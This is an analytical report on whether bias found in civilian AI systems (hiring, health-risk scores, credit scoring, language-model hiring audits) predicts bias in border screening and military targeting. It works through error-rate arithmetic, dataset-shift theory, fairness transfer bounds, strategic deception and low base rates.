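# Whether fairness failures in civilian AI predict failures in targeting, border screening and other coercive uses

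## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness ask whether automated systems treat some groups worse than others. Much of the evidence comes from hiring, lending and medicine, where researchers and journalists have repeatedly found systems that erred more often, or did more harm, when the person was a woman, Black or poor. Armies, border agencies and police forces now use systems built with the same statistical methods, but outsiders seldom get to test those systems. So people infer from the civilian evidence that if a tool failed some group in a clinic or an office, a similar tool will fail some group at a border or in a war.

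Fisher (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Warfare, and Bias*, wrote for the Peace Research Institute Oslo that lessons for warfare "can be learnt" from biased AI in non-military settings. Her examples were Amazon's face recognition and a risk score used in American courts. The court score is an awkward example because a judge can use it to detain someone, which is already a coercive use. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, a talk at a United Nations side event, moved from face recognition that works less well for people of colour and voice recognition that works less well for women to weapons that would use software to pick their targets. The suspicion that such failures will carry over is reasonable, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

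A fairness failure is an unjustified, systematic difference between groups in how often, or how badly, a system errs or causes harm. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that some experts call any skew a bias, as when a self-driving car trained in London drives best in London, while others use the word only for unfair treatment. This report is concerned only with unfair treatment.

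A coercive use is one in which the state may kill, detain, search, refuse entry to or withdraw support from a person on the strength of a system's output. Four kinds matter:

- Biometric checks compare a face, voice or fingerprint with a record, or estimate a person's age from a photograph.
- Risk scores mark out travellers, visa applicants or benefit claimants for closer scrutiny.
- Target recognition picks out vehicles, buildings or people in what a sensor records.
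- Target lists name people or places to attack, often on the basis of phone and location data.

Military systems also differ in what happens after an error. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, from decision-support systems, which propose targets to a person. A misidentification by an autonomous weapon does harm directly, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it.

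### Counting errors in two groups

Most of these systems compute a score, and someone sets the threshold above which it counts as a match or an alarm. Suppose a border agency screens 1,000 travellers for false papers, 500 from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False papers, flagged | 80 | 38 |
| False papers, missed | 20 | 12 |
| Papers in order, flagged | 40 | 90 |
| Papers in order, let through | 360 | 360 |
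| Base rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 50 of 500 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 40 of 400 = 10% | 90 of 450 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 12 of 50 = 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 120 = 67% | 38 of 128 = 30% |

The base rate is the share of people screened who are what the system looks for. The false positive rate is the share of honest travellers whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of travellers with false papers whom it misses. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged travellers who do have false papers. The equalized odds gap is the largest difference between groups in either error rate. Here the false positive rates differ by 10 percentage points and the false negative rates by 4, so the gap is 10 points. In their survey of fairness measures, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) formally define equalized odds as requiring both differences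 to stay below some small tolerance.

False positive rate and predictive value are easy to confuse. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that both depend on the number of people wrongly flagged, but they are shares of different totals. An honest traveller in group B wants to know the false positive rate, which is their one in five chance of a search, while an officer with a flagged traveller at the desk wants to know the predictive value, which is the chance that the flag is correct.

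Suppose engineers now repair the system so that group B gets exactly group A's error rates. It would flag 40 of the 50 people with false papers and 45 of the 450 without, which gives a predictive value of 47 percent, still well short of group A's 67. The remaining difference comes entirely from the base rates. (Real base rates at a border are usually far lower than these, which pulls predictive value down further.) Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) has the general rule, in which *p* is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the predictive value:

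FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a score has the same predictive value for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. This explains the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, recount that critics attacked it because it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones, while defenders replied that a given score meant about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. Both sides could therefore be right about the numbers, and "the court score was biased" is incomplete as a premise unless the measure is specified.

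The error gap between groups depends on the threshold as well as the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent and a score means the same probability in both. With a single threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent and the false negative rates are 28.2 and 52.6 percent, an equalized odds gap of about 24 points. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30, without changing the model, brings its false positive rate to 26.9 percent and its false negative rate to 26.6 percent, and the gap shrinks to under 2 points. It also lowers the predictive value in that group, from 68.5 to about 54 percent by Chouldechova's equation. An error gap therefore depends on the model, the threshold and the population together, and a change of setting can alter all three.

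### Three civilian failures and their causes

In 2014 Amazon began building an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The public account comes from a Reuters story, published in Arab News as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relies on five anonymous people familiar with the work. Amazon trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", and it favoured verbs that men used more, such as "executed". Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but could not rule out bias from other terms, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

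The usual explanation is that past decisions served as labels, so the software learned to look for people like those the company had already favoured. Pessach and Shmueli call the male-dominated record "one suspected reason", and that caution seems right. The story gives no error rates. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so part of the problem was that it hardly worked. Recruiters looked at its rankings but never relied on them alone.

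The cause of the health-risk failure is much better established, because Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted. American hospitals use health-risk scores to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

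The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the next year's cost of care as a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for the need that the hospital wanted to identify. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. An auditor who checked the score only against its own label would have passed it. In a simulation that removed the difference in health between the two groups at a given score, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, and the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 percent.

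Credit scoring shows a third cause, in which a score can be less accurate for a group without being too low for it on average. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records for 50 million people to study VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American score. Lenders do not learn whether an applicant they reject would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how rejected mortgage applicants handled other debts, such as car loans. The score did 7 to 9 percent worse for minority or low-income applicants on a standard measure of how well a score separates people who later default from people who do not.

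They then tested whether the model or the data caused the difference. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the disadvantaged groups more weight narrowed it much. Features of the records, such as thin files with few loans or few years of history, explained about half of it. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise across groups cut the disparity in approval rates by roughly half.

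The remedy for one of these cases does not carry over to the others. Choosing a better label removed most of the bias in the hospital algorithm, but it would not add any information to a thin credit file. Deleting the word "women's" did not convince Amazon that its hiring tool was fair. Even among civilian uses, then, "the algorithm was biased" is too coarse a description to predict much from.

### Hiring by language model in 2026

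In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious job applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. For each application, the model had to say yes or no to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, whereas someone who knew only the Amazon story would expect hiring software to prefer men.

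The earlier result in this reversal comes from a single model, so it would be rash to infer a general trend of progress from the change. The new direction is also unsettled. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage with 40,726 requests, again varying only names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured, and the models nearly always identified an undisguised fairness test as one.

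A third audit, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), again found bias against women and non-White candidates. The six models it tested, whose weights anyone can download, scored women lower when a job advert used "agentic" wording, which stresses drive and assertiveness, and scored non-White candidates lower when the advert used coded exclusionary language. The audit stated each candidate's group outright instead of hinting at it through a name, and this explicit label was the main driver of the bias. So even within one civilian task, the disadvantaged group has varied with the age of the model, the wording of the advert and the design of the test.

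### Four meanings of "predict"

The weakest claim is that *some gap will appear*. This is nearly always true because, by Chouldechova's equation, an imperfect system applied to groups with different base rates must show a gap in predictive value or in at least one error rate. That reasoning depends little on the civilian record, and the example of Amazon's tool adds nothing to it. The claim becomes informative once it includes a measure, a gap size that would matter and a reason to call the gap unjustified.

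A bolder claim is that *the same group will bear the failure*. Amazon's tool was biased against women. Fisher cites the researcher Sarah Shoker, who argued that under the Bush and Obama administrations the threshold for killing men with drones was lower than for killing women. A targeting system that learned from such decisions would be biased for the same reason as Amazon's tool, but against men. Some groups at risk in war may also have no counterpart in a civilian audit. Bruun and Bo give the example of migrant workers who use prepaid phones where a system treats such phones as a sign of the enemy.

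The same error can harm people in one use and benefit them in another. A score that was too low for Black patients meant they received less care, whereas a border risk score that was too low for Black travellers would spare them searches. Within a single military operation, errors in either direction can kill. Bruun and Bo describe civilians whom a system mistakes for threats, and civilians near a target whom it fails to detect, such as wheelchair users missing from its training data.

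A further claim is that *the gap will be of similar size*. The three classic cases cannot be compared in this way even with each other, because one yields no error rates, another yields a difference in illness at a given score, and the third yields a loss of predictive power. A number from a civilian setting can be applied to a coercive one only if both use the same measure and have comparable thresholds and populations. The number must also hold under dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use.

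The last claim is that a clean civilian record predicts a clean record in other uses. It needs its own evidence, because a failure can be a useful warning even where a pass guarantees nothing. The hospital score, for example, passed when judged on cost. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that clearing a model under one question format does not certify it for others, and Buyl and De Bie warn that fairness measured during training may no longer hold after deployment.

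### What might carry over

A civilian failure is informative about a coercive use only if the two have something in common. The most direct link is *the trained model*. If a company sells the same face matcher to banks and border police, a test at the bank is also a test of the software used at the border, although the photographs and the threshold may differ. A looser link is *the training data*. Two different models trained on the same pictures may both perform poorly on faces that seldom appear in them.

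Often neither carries over. Amazon's résumé reader, for example, will not be used at a checkpoint. But the cause of a failure could recur, and Obermeyer and colleagues make this limited claim when they write that the mechanisms they found "likely operate elsewhere". All three civilian causes have plausible counterparts in coercive uses. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, argue that the labels behind target lists, such as the traits supposed to mark a terrorist suspect, are likely to contain racial and religious stereotypes. Buyl and De Bie point to predictive policing, where arrests are used to measure crime although police watch some groups more closely. Bode and Bhila also note that many military decisions lack suitable training data, a problem similar to the thin credit file. These parallels are good reasons to look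 for failures in coercive uses, but they do not establish an error rate.

*The institution's habits* are the remaining candidate. Bode and Bhila stress automation bias, the tendency of users to trust a machine's output without question. The hospital is a mild civilian parallel, because its doctors' judgement corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. But a hospital's habits do not transfer to an army with the software, and armies have their own habits. Acheson describes the American "signature strikes", which attacked people for patterns of behaviour without firm knowledge of who they were. Habits of that kind would be a reason to worry about a targeting system even if no civilian algorithm had ever failed.

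How much a civilian failure can predict depends on which of these links holds. If the images, people and threshold are similar enough in both uses, a shared model might let us predict which group is affected, or even the size of the gap. A shared cause supports less. It gives a reason to expect some gap, but identifying the affected group requires knowing whom the labels or missing records disfavour in the new setting.

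## When a fairness result survives a change of setting

A bank and a border agency may see different gaps between groups even if they run the same face matcher at the same threshold, because they process different people and images. Whether the gap changes depends on which part of the data has changed, and there are fairly definite mathematical results on this.

### The parts of dataset shift

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, divide dataset shift into three parts:

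- *Demographic shift* is a change in who is present. A border post may process more young men than a bank branch does.
- *Covariate shift* is a change in what the features look like for people who are otherwise alike, for example because the new camera is worse.
- *Label shift* is a change in how often the label applies within a group, or in the standard for applying it. An agency might find more false papers because more travellers carry them, or because its officers have begun to count a misspelt name as false.

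Demographic shift, a change in the relative sizes of groups, does not by itself change a fairness result. If the members of each group are just like those in the original setting, the rates within each group and the difference between them stay the same, and only the overall rate changes. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that returns a positive result for 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, but the gap stays at 40 points.

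Real changes of setting are rarely this simple. Schrouff and colleagues use the term *compound shift* for cases where several parts of the data change at once, often because an unrecorded cause affects all of them. Their example is a new medical device that produces different images and reaches some groups, and healthier or sicker members of those groups, before others. They found compound shifts in both medical applications they examined. A move from a bank to a border post seems at least as likely to involve compound shift, since the people, their reasons for coming and the cameras all differ.

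### Three conditions for a result to carry over

Let V be a system's inputs, f(V) its output, A a person's group, Y the true label and S the setting, original or new. Y ⊥ S | V means that once we know the inputs, knowing the setting doesn't help us predict the label. Schrouff and colleagues collect three conditions, drawn largely from *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019). All three assume that the model and the threshold stay the same.

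- Classification error for a given input, P(Y ≠ f(V) | V, S), stays the same if Y ⊥ S | V. In words, the same inputs carry the same chance of the label in both settings.
- The demographic parity gap, which is the largest difference between groups in the share of people whom the system flags, stays the same if V ⊥ S | A. Each group, taken as a whole, must look the same in both settings.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if V ⊥ S | Y, A. Within each group, the people who have the label must look as they did before, and so must the people who lack it.

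These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a gap might happen to stay the same even where its condition fails. The condition for classification error ensures only that the error for each given input stays the same. Average error also depends on how common difficult inputs are, so the gap can still change if they become more common in only one group.

Stable accuracy does not imply stable fairness either. Singh and colleagues simulated a flu test for use at several sites, some of which measured body temperature less reliably than others. A model that ignored temperature kept its accuracy from site to site, but its error rates differed more between adults and children. A vendor's evidence that a model stayed accurate after a move therefore doesn't show whether the gap in error rates between groups changed.

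### Why prevalence alone leaves the equalized odds gap intact

In group B, the imaginary border agency's system flagged 20 percent of honest travellers and missed 24 percent of those with false papers. Suppose the number of group B travellers with false papers doubles, from 50 in 500 to 100 in 500, while the forgeries and everyone's features look the same as before. The system now misses 24 of the 100 and flags 80 of the 400 honest travellers, so the rates are still 24 and 20 percent. We compute each error rate within one true class, so changing the size of a class changes its number of errors in the same proportion. Group A has not changed either, so the equalized odds gap is still 10 points.

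The demographic parity gap does widen, from 1.6 to 7.2 points. The system still flags 24 percent of group A, but it now flags 31.2 percent of group B, up from 25.6 percent. Predictive value also changes.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result for base rates that change by different amounts in different groups. The share of a group that a system flags is

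π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where π is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and TPR the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. The base rate affects the total but neither of the error rates. On synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed near 3 points however far the base rates moved, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to over 20. Asiaee and Aryan built those data so that features within each class stayed fixed, so the experiment confirms the algebra without telling us how often real settings obey it.

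This result applies to unfair systems as well as fair ones. Where the equalized odds condition holds, a 10-point gap at the bank remains a 10-point gap against the same group at the border, even if impostors are a hundred times rarer there. This is the strongest theoretical support for arguing from civilian failures. The result no longer holds if the agency moves the threshold to suit the new base rate, or if the standard changes. For example, if officers start counting misspelt names as false papers, the category of travellers with "false papers" will contain different people, who may be hard for the system to tell from honest ones.

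### How dim light can create a gap

Take a system that errs on 2 percent of well-lit images and 20 percent of dim ones, whatever the group. In the original setting 90 percent of the images are well lit for both groups, so each group has an error rate of

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

In the new setting, members of one group mostly cross the border at night, and 60 percent of their images are dim. Their error rate becomes

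0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

The other group stays at 3.8 percent. The gap has grown from 0 to 9 points, though the unchanged model is still equally accurate for both groups at any given light level. The condition for classification error can hold here, since each image is as easy or hard as it was before. The equalized odds condition fails because the mix of light levels in one group's images has changed. An auditor in the original setting would have had no reason to single out that group, since the gap comes from the hours when its members travel.

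An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, use a similar weighted average to explain why a model stops being fair. A model that is fair in good light and unfair in bad light will look fair in a test with 90 percent good light, and unfair when the proportions reverse. They conclude that a model which is fair at every light level stays fair when the proportions change. But their equation uses the same proportions of good and bad light for both groups. In the example above the proportions differ between groups, so fairness at every light level does not guarantee fairness overall.

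Testing by light level would still have helped, because an auditor who knew the two error rates and the new proportions could have predicted the 12.8 percent. Such a prediction works only for conditions that occurred in the test. When a new setting introduces something the original lacked, such as a new kind of scanner, An and colleagues regard the model's performance as unpredictable. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on choosing training data with fairness in mind, likewise describes fairness outside the assessed contexts as "an extrapolation".

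### What a transfer bound guarantees

Even where no condition holds exactly, one can still estimate how large the gap could get. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) consider the largest gap that could occur in any new population within a stated distance of the original, with a separate distance for each group. In its simplest form, the upper limit on this gap is the old gap plus, for each group, the largest allowed shift multiplied by the gap's sensitivity to that shift.

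If there are two groups and only their base rates change, the sensitivity of the demographic parity gap to each group's base rate is the difference between that group's true and false positive rates. For the border agency, this difference is 70 points in group A and 56 in group B. If each base rate may move by up to 10 points, the gap cannot exceed 1.6 + 7 + 5.6 = 14.2 points. The guarantee is weaker for a more accurate system because the share of people it flags follows the base rate more closely.

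Chen and colleagues give another limit for covariate shift, by which they mean that the mix of features changes while the same features keep the same chance of the label. Each group then adds

√(β(1 − β) × Var(ω))

to the demographic parity gap, where β is the share of the group that the system flagged in the original setting and ω is how many times more common each input is in the new one. If inputs typically become 10 percent more or less common, the variance is 0.01 and the agency's gap can be at most about 10 points. If half of the inputs vanish and the rest become twice as common, the variance is 1 and the limit is about 88 points, which rules out almost nothing.

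To use these limits, an agency must know which kind of shift it faces, how large the shift could be in each group, and how often the system flagged each group in the original setting. The vendor's tests may provide the flag rates, but the rest requires data from the new setting, or at least a defensible guess about it. Chen and colleagues had such data when they tested their limits on 1.6 million American census records, using models that predicted who earned more than $50,000. They first compared the records and found that states differed mainly in features and years mainly in labels. The limit for changes over time was of the right order of magnitude, but the limit for moves between states was useful only at some thresholds.

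Even a tight limit does not indicate which group will fare worse. Adding the limit for features to the limit for labels also does not give a limit for a compound shift. According to Chen and colleagues, combining them would require more information about the intermediate distributions.

Theory from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended these guarantees by letting one part of the data change while holding another fixed. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) measures the distance between two populations by how far people's features would have to move to turn one into the other, and computes the largest fairness gap within a chosen distance. It holds the group and label shares fixed, so base rates cannot change, whereas Asiaee and Aryan let base rates change and hold the features fixed. Ehyaei and colleagues also found that the measured gap can vary widely between random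 samples of 1,000 people from the same dataset, so some apparent failures to transfer may be noise.

Taturyan and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the new setting. It trains a model whose overall rate of positive results stays near a chosen level across a range of group mixtures, as long as only the mixture changes. When they trained the model on census data from California and tested it in eleven other states, its rate stayed closer to the chosen level than the rates of rival methods did. The rate still varied somewhat with the racial mix, as expected if the states also differ in other ways.

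Another result from Asiaee and Aryan may be the most practical of the new ones for a border agency. If only base rates have changed, the agency can estimate its errors in the new setting without knowing which travellers had false papers. But it cannot confirm that only base rates have changed without knowing the true status of some travellers, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, equalized odds cannot be tested without labelled data from the new setting.

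*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) treats every fairness problem as a problem of dataset shift. An expert draws a causal diagram and marks each path in it as fair or unfair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on a dataset, possibly hypothetical, without the unfair paths. The result depends on who decides which paths are unfair, and a border agency and the travellers it searches may disagree about that.

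### From a clinic or bank to a border post or battlefield

Whether a condition holds between two real settings is an empirical question, and for coercive uses most of the evidence needed to answer it is missing. Some cases are still clearer than others.

The condition for classification error, that the same inputs carry the same chance of the label in both settings, is most likely to hold in identity checks. Whether two sharp photographs show the same person doesn't depend on where they were taken, although with blurred photographs the chance that they show an impostor depends on how common impostors are. The condition is much less likely to hold for risk scores. A thin credit file may carry a known chance of default, but that doesn't tell us the chance that a traveller will overstay a visa, which is a different label. Targeting is probably worse still. A man with a long object on his shoulder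 is likely to be carrying a tool in a peaceful farming district, but this is much less certain near a front line.

The demographic parity condition is the least plausible. It would require the members of a group who arrive at a border post to collectively resemble the members of that group in a clinic's waiting room, who are there because they are ill. But it is also the easiest to check, because it is the only one of these conditions that Singh and colleagues consider testable without labels from the new setting. The agency needs only the inputs and each person's group.

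Most arguments from an error gap measured in civilian use to one in coercive use need the equalized odds condition. The condition is plausible if a bank and an airport gate both photograph cooperative people face-on in steady light and both check whether two pictures show the same person. The share of impostors can then differ between them without affecting the gap. The condition is doubtful at a land crossing after dark, for the reason given in the lighting example. It can hardly be stated for a clinic and a battlefield, because hospital records do not sort people into fighters and civilians and so give no error rate for that distinction.

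### When the people sought change their behaviour

Some changes of setting, such as dim light, are accidental, but smugglers and soldiers also alter their appearance on purpose. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, warned that autonomous systems need to receive data that match the data used to develop and test them, and called conflict environments "harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial". *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a law article on countermeasures against military AI, classes such countermeasures as generally lawful ruses of war, with exceptions such as human shielding. An attacking army therefore has to expect them, and they do not reduce its own duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions.

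Deception can break all three conditions at once. Suppose smugglers learn to copy the documents and routes of honest travellers. A traveller with those inputs is now more likely to be a smuggler, and the inputs have changed both for the smugglers' group as a whole and for the smugglers within it. At first only the false negative rate rises. Honest travellers look the same as before, so at a fixed threshold the system flags them no more often. When the agency responds by lowering the threshold or retraining the model, the system will flag more of the honest travellers whom the smugglers imitate. If those travellers belong mostly to one group, most of the additional false flags will fall on that group, and no test run before the deception could have identified which group it would be.

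In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) analyse a gentler case, in which applicants for a benefit misreport their features. They compare an ordinary classifier with one trained to narrow a gap between groups. For a system with a single feature and a threshold, they prove under mild assumptions that lying can make the "fair" classifier less fair than the ordinary one exactly when its threshold is higher. The reversal happens where many members of the advantaged group are just above the ordinary threshold. Raising the threshold excludes them and narrows the gap, but they are then just below the new threshold, and a small lie gets them back in. Such reversals were common in their experiments on several datasets. Lying may also be easier for one group than another, and *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which such differences widened gaps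 even under fairness constraints.

A traveller who wants to avoid a search resembles these applicants, with passage as the benefit. A soldier hiding from a drone resembles them less, since he can also attack the sensor, and civilians nearby may have no way to adapt. The result is a good reason to distrust a fairness repair that engineers tested only on people who were not trying to fool it, but it does not provide an error rate for a border or a war.

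Chen and colleagues also treat strategic behaviour as a form of shift, and their limit on the gap rises with each group's budget for changing its features. But in their worked case, changing features can be a real improvement, as when a borrower pays off a debt, so the same features keep the same meaning. Forging a passport changes the features without any real improvement. Their general method, which takes the worst case within a stated distance, would also cover forgery if someone could say in advance how far an opponent can go.

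## What a low base rate does to the same error rates

A change in the base rate alone leaves a system's error rates where they were, but it can completely change what a flag is worth. Take a system that catches 90 percent of the people it looks for in both of two groups, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else in group A and 2 percent in group B. A bank might use it to predict which borrowers will default, with a base rate of 20 percent. A border agency might use it to look for dangerous travellers, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. These are the results for a million people screened in each group:

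| | Bank (20%) | Border (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged, in either group | 180,000 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged, group A | 8,000 | 9,999 |
| Wrongly flagged, group B | 16,000 | 19,998 |
| Share of flags that are wrong, group A | 4.3% | 99.1% |
| Share of flags that are wrong, group B | 8.2% | 99.6% |
| Wrong flags per correct flag, group A | 0.04 | 111 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag, group B | 0.09 | 222 |

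The gap between the groups in the share of flags that are wrong is about 4 points at the bank and less than half a point at the border, so an auditor who compares these shares might conclude that the disparity has nearly vanished. The shares are correct, but it is also correct that the border system flags about 10,000 more innocent travellers in group B than in group A, which is a mass harm if a flag means a search or a night in a cell.

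Group B already receives 8,000 extra wrong flags at the bank, because most people are innocent in both settings, so the low base rate accounts for only 2,000 of the 10,000 at the border. Its main effect is to reduce the benefit that can be weighed against those wrong flags, as the number of true finds falls from 180,000 to 90. At the bank, group B receives one extra wrong flag for every 22 or so defaulters caught, while at the border it receives 111 for every dangerous traveller caught.

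The disappearance of the gap between the groups also depends on measuring it by subtraction. If the auditor looks at correct flags instead, they make up 0.9 percent of all flags in group A and 0.45 percent in group B, so a flag on a member of group B is half as likely to be right. At the bank, the two figures were 96 and 92 percent.

One result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* helps to choose between these measures. Suppose everyone who is flagged gets one penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one. The expected difference in penalty between innocent members of two groups is then the difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates, whatever the base rate. An innocent member of group B runs an extra 1 percentage point risk of being flagged in both settings, but the penalty is a refused loan in one and detention in the other.

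Closing the gap would leave most of the harm in place. If engineers lowered group B's false positive rate to 1 percent, each group would still have 111 wrong flags for every correct one. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) note that debiasing would not remove the problem in the European Union's screening of passenger name records, the data that airlines hold on each booking. They cite an estimate of 500,000 false positives a year at an assumed accuracy of 99.9 percent.

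### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova's equation follows from counting flags. In a group of N people with base rate p, the system correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones gives

(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − p) / p] × [FPR / (1 − FNR)]

which is Chouldechova's equation, rearranged. Now suppose two groups have the same predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate. Everything in the equation except (1 − p) / p is then the same for both, so p must be the same too. Groups with different base rates therefore have to differ in at least one of the three measures.

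The argument does not hold if the system raises no false alarms. Predictive value is then 100 percent in both groups whatever their base rates, and the system can have the same miss rate in both. (A system that never catches anyone is also an exception, with a predictive value of zero in both groups.) Changing the threshold does not generally solve the problem. Some critics of the journalists who attacked COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, thought the journalists had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a significant gap in error rates at the critics' higher threshold.

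Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a companion result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They ask for three things:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent have the property in question.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
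- *Balance for the negative class*: people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If y is the average score of people who have the property and x is the average score of people who lack it, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). For two different values of p, the same x and y can satisfy this only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

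Another theorem in the paper shows that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if it is almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal. This theorem rules out very little where danger is rare, because the base rates can then be almost equal. If 1 traveller in 10,000 is dangerous in one group and 2 in 10,000 in another, the base rates differ by only 0.0001. Yet if both groups had group A's error rates, flags would be right 0.9 percent of the time in the first group and 1.8 percent in the second.

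Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks reformers should stop looking for the right formula for fairness and instead reduce both the social disparities that feed into decisions and the harm that adverse decisions cause. The second remedy does not suit an air strike, but it does suit a border post, where a flag might lead to a quick check of documents that the traveller never notices.

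### Base rates that nobody knows

A lender can count defaults among its past borrowers, but a border agency learns whether its suspicions were correct mainly for the people it searches, and an intelligence agency may never learn. In a book chapter on O'Reilly's site, Sam Savage says he has no idea how many terrorists are in the United States and assumes, for the sake of argument, 3,000, or one person in 100,000.

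Such guesses matter. Schneier (2012), in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, carries a calculation about FAST, an American project to detect criminal intent. Even at 99.99 percent accuracy, it would falsely accuse 99 people for every terrorist it found. That ratio implies about one terrorist per million people. With Savage's guess it would be about 10 to 1. (FAST's first field tests reportedly reached 70 percent accuracy, though it is unclear what that number measured.)

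Governments, agencies and scholars also disagree about who counts as a terrorist, as Yee (2025) points out in *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, so a model learns the judgement of whoever labelled its data. Yee cites Shoker's account of drone strikes before 2012, when the Obama administration routinely left men and boys of military age out of its counts of collateral damage. Such a rule raises the recorded base rate among men by definition. An auditor who relied on those records would find that the strikes had almost never killed a man by mistake, regardless of how many civilians had died.

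The operation can also change the base rate. If half the smugglers learn about a checkpoint and take another road, false alarms per smuggler caught roughly double. An agency also changes the base rate when it decides whom to screen. EU countries may extend passenger screening from air to sea travel, and if ferries carry a smaller share of serious criminals than aircraft do, the base rate falls even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

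### Thresholds set by staff and by accepted harm

Banks can weigh their losses on defaults against the profit they forgo by rejecting good customers, because both are measured in money. The errors in a search for rare and dangerous people have no such common unit. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) argues that designers of such a search must above all avoid misses, so the search will catch innocent people and need a second step to narrow the results.

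Staff have to narrow down the alarms that a screening system produces. In 2024 German authorities screened about 153 million air passengers and got 207,409 database hits, according to figures from the German parliament. The government funded about 217 posts for the system. A false positive rate of 1 percent would have produced about 1.5 million false alarms, more than seven times the number of hits, so an agency with that staff would have to raise the threshold for an alarm.

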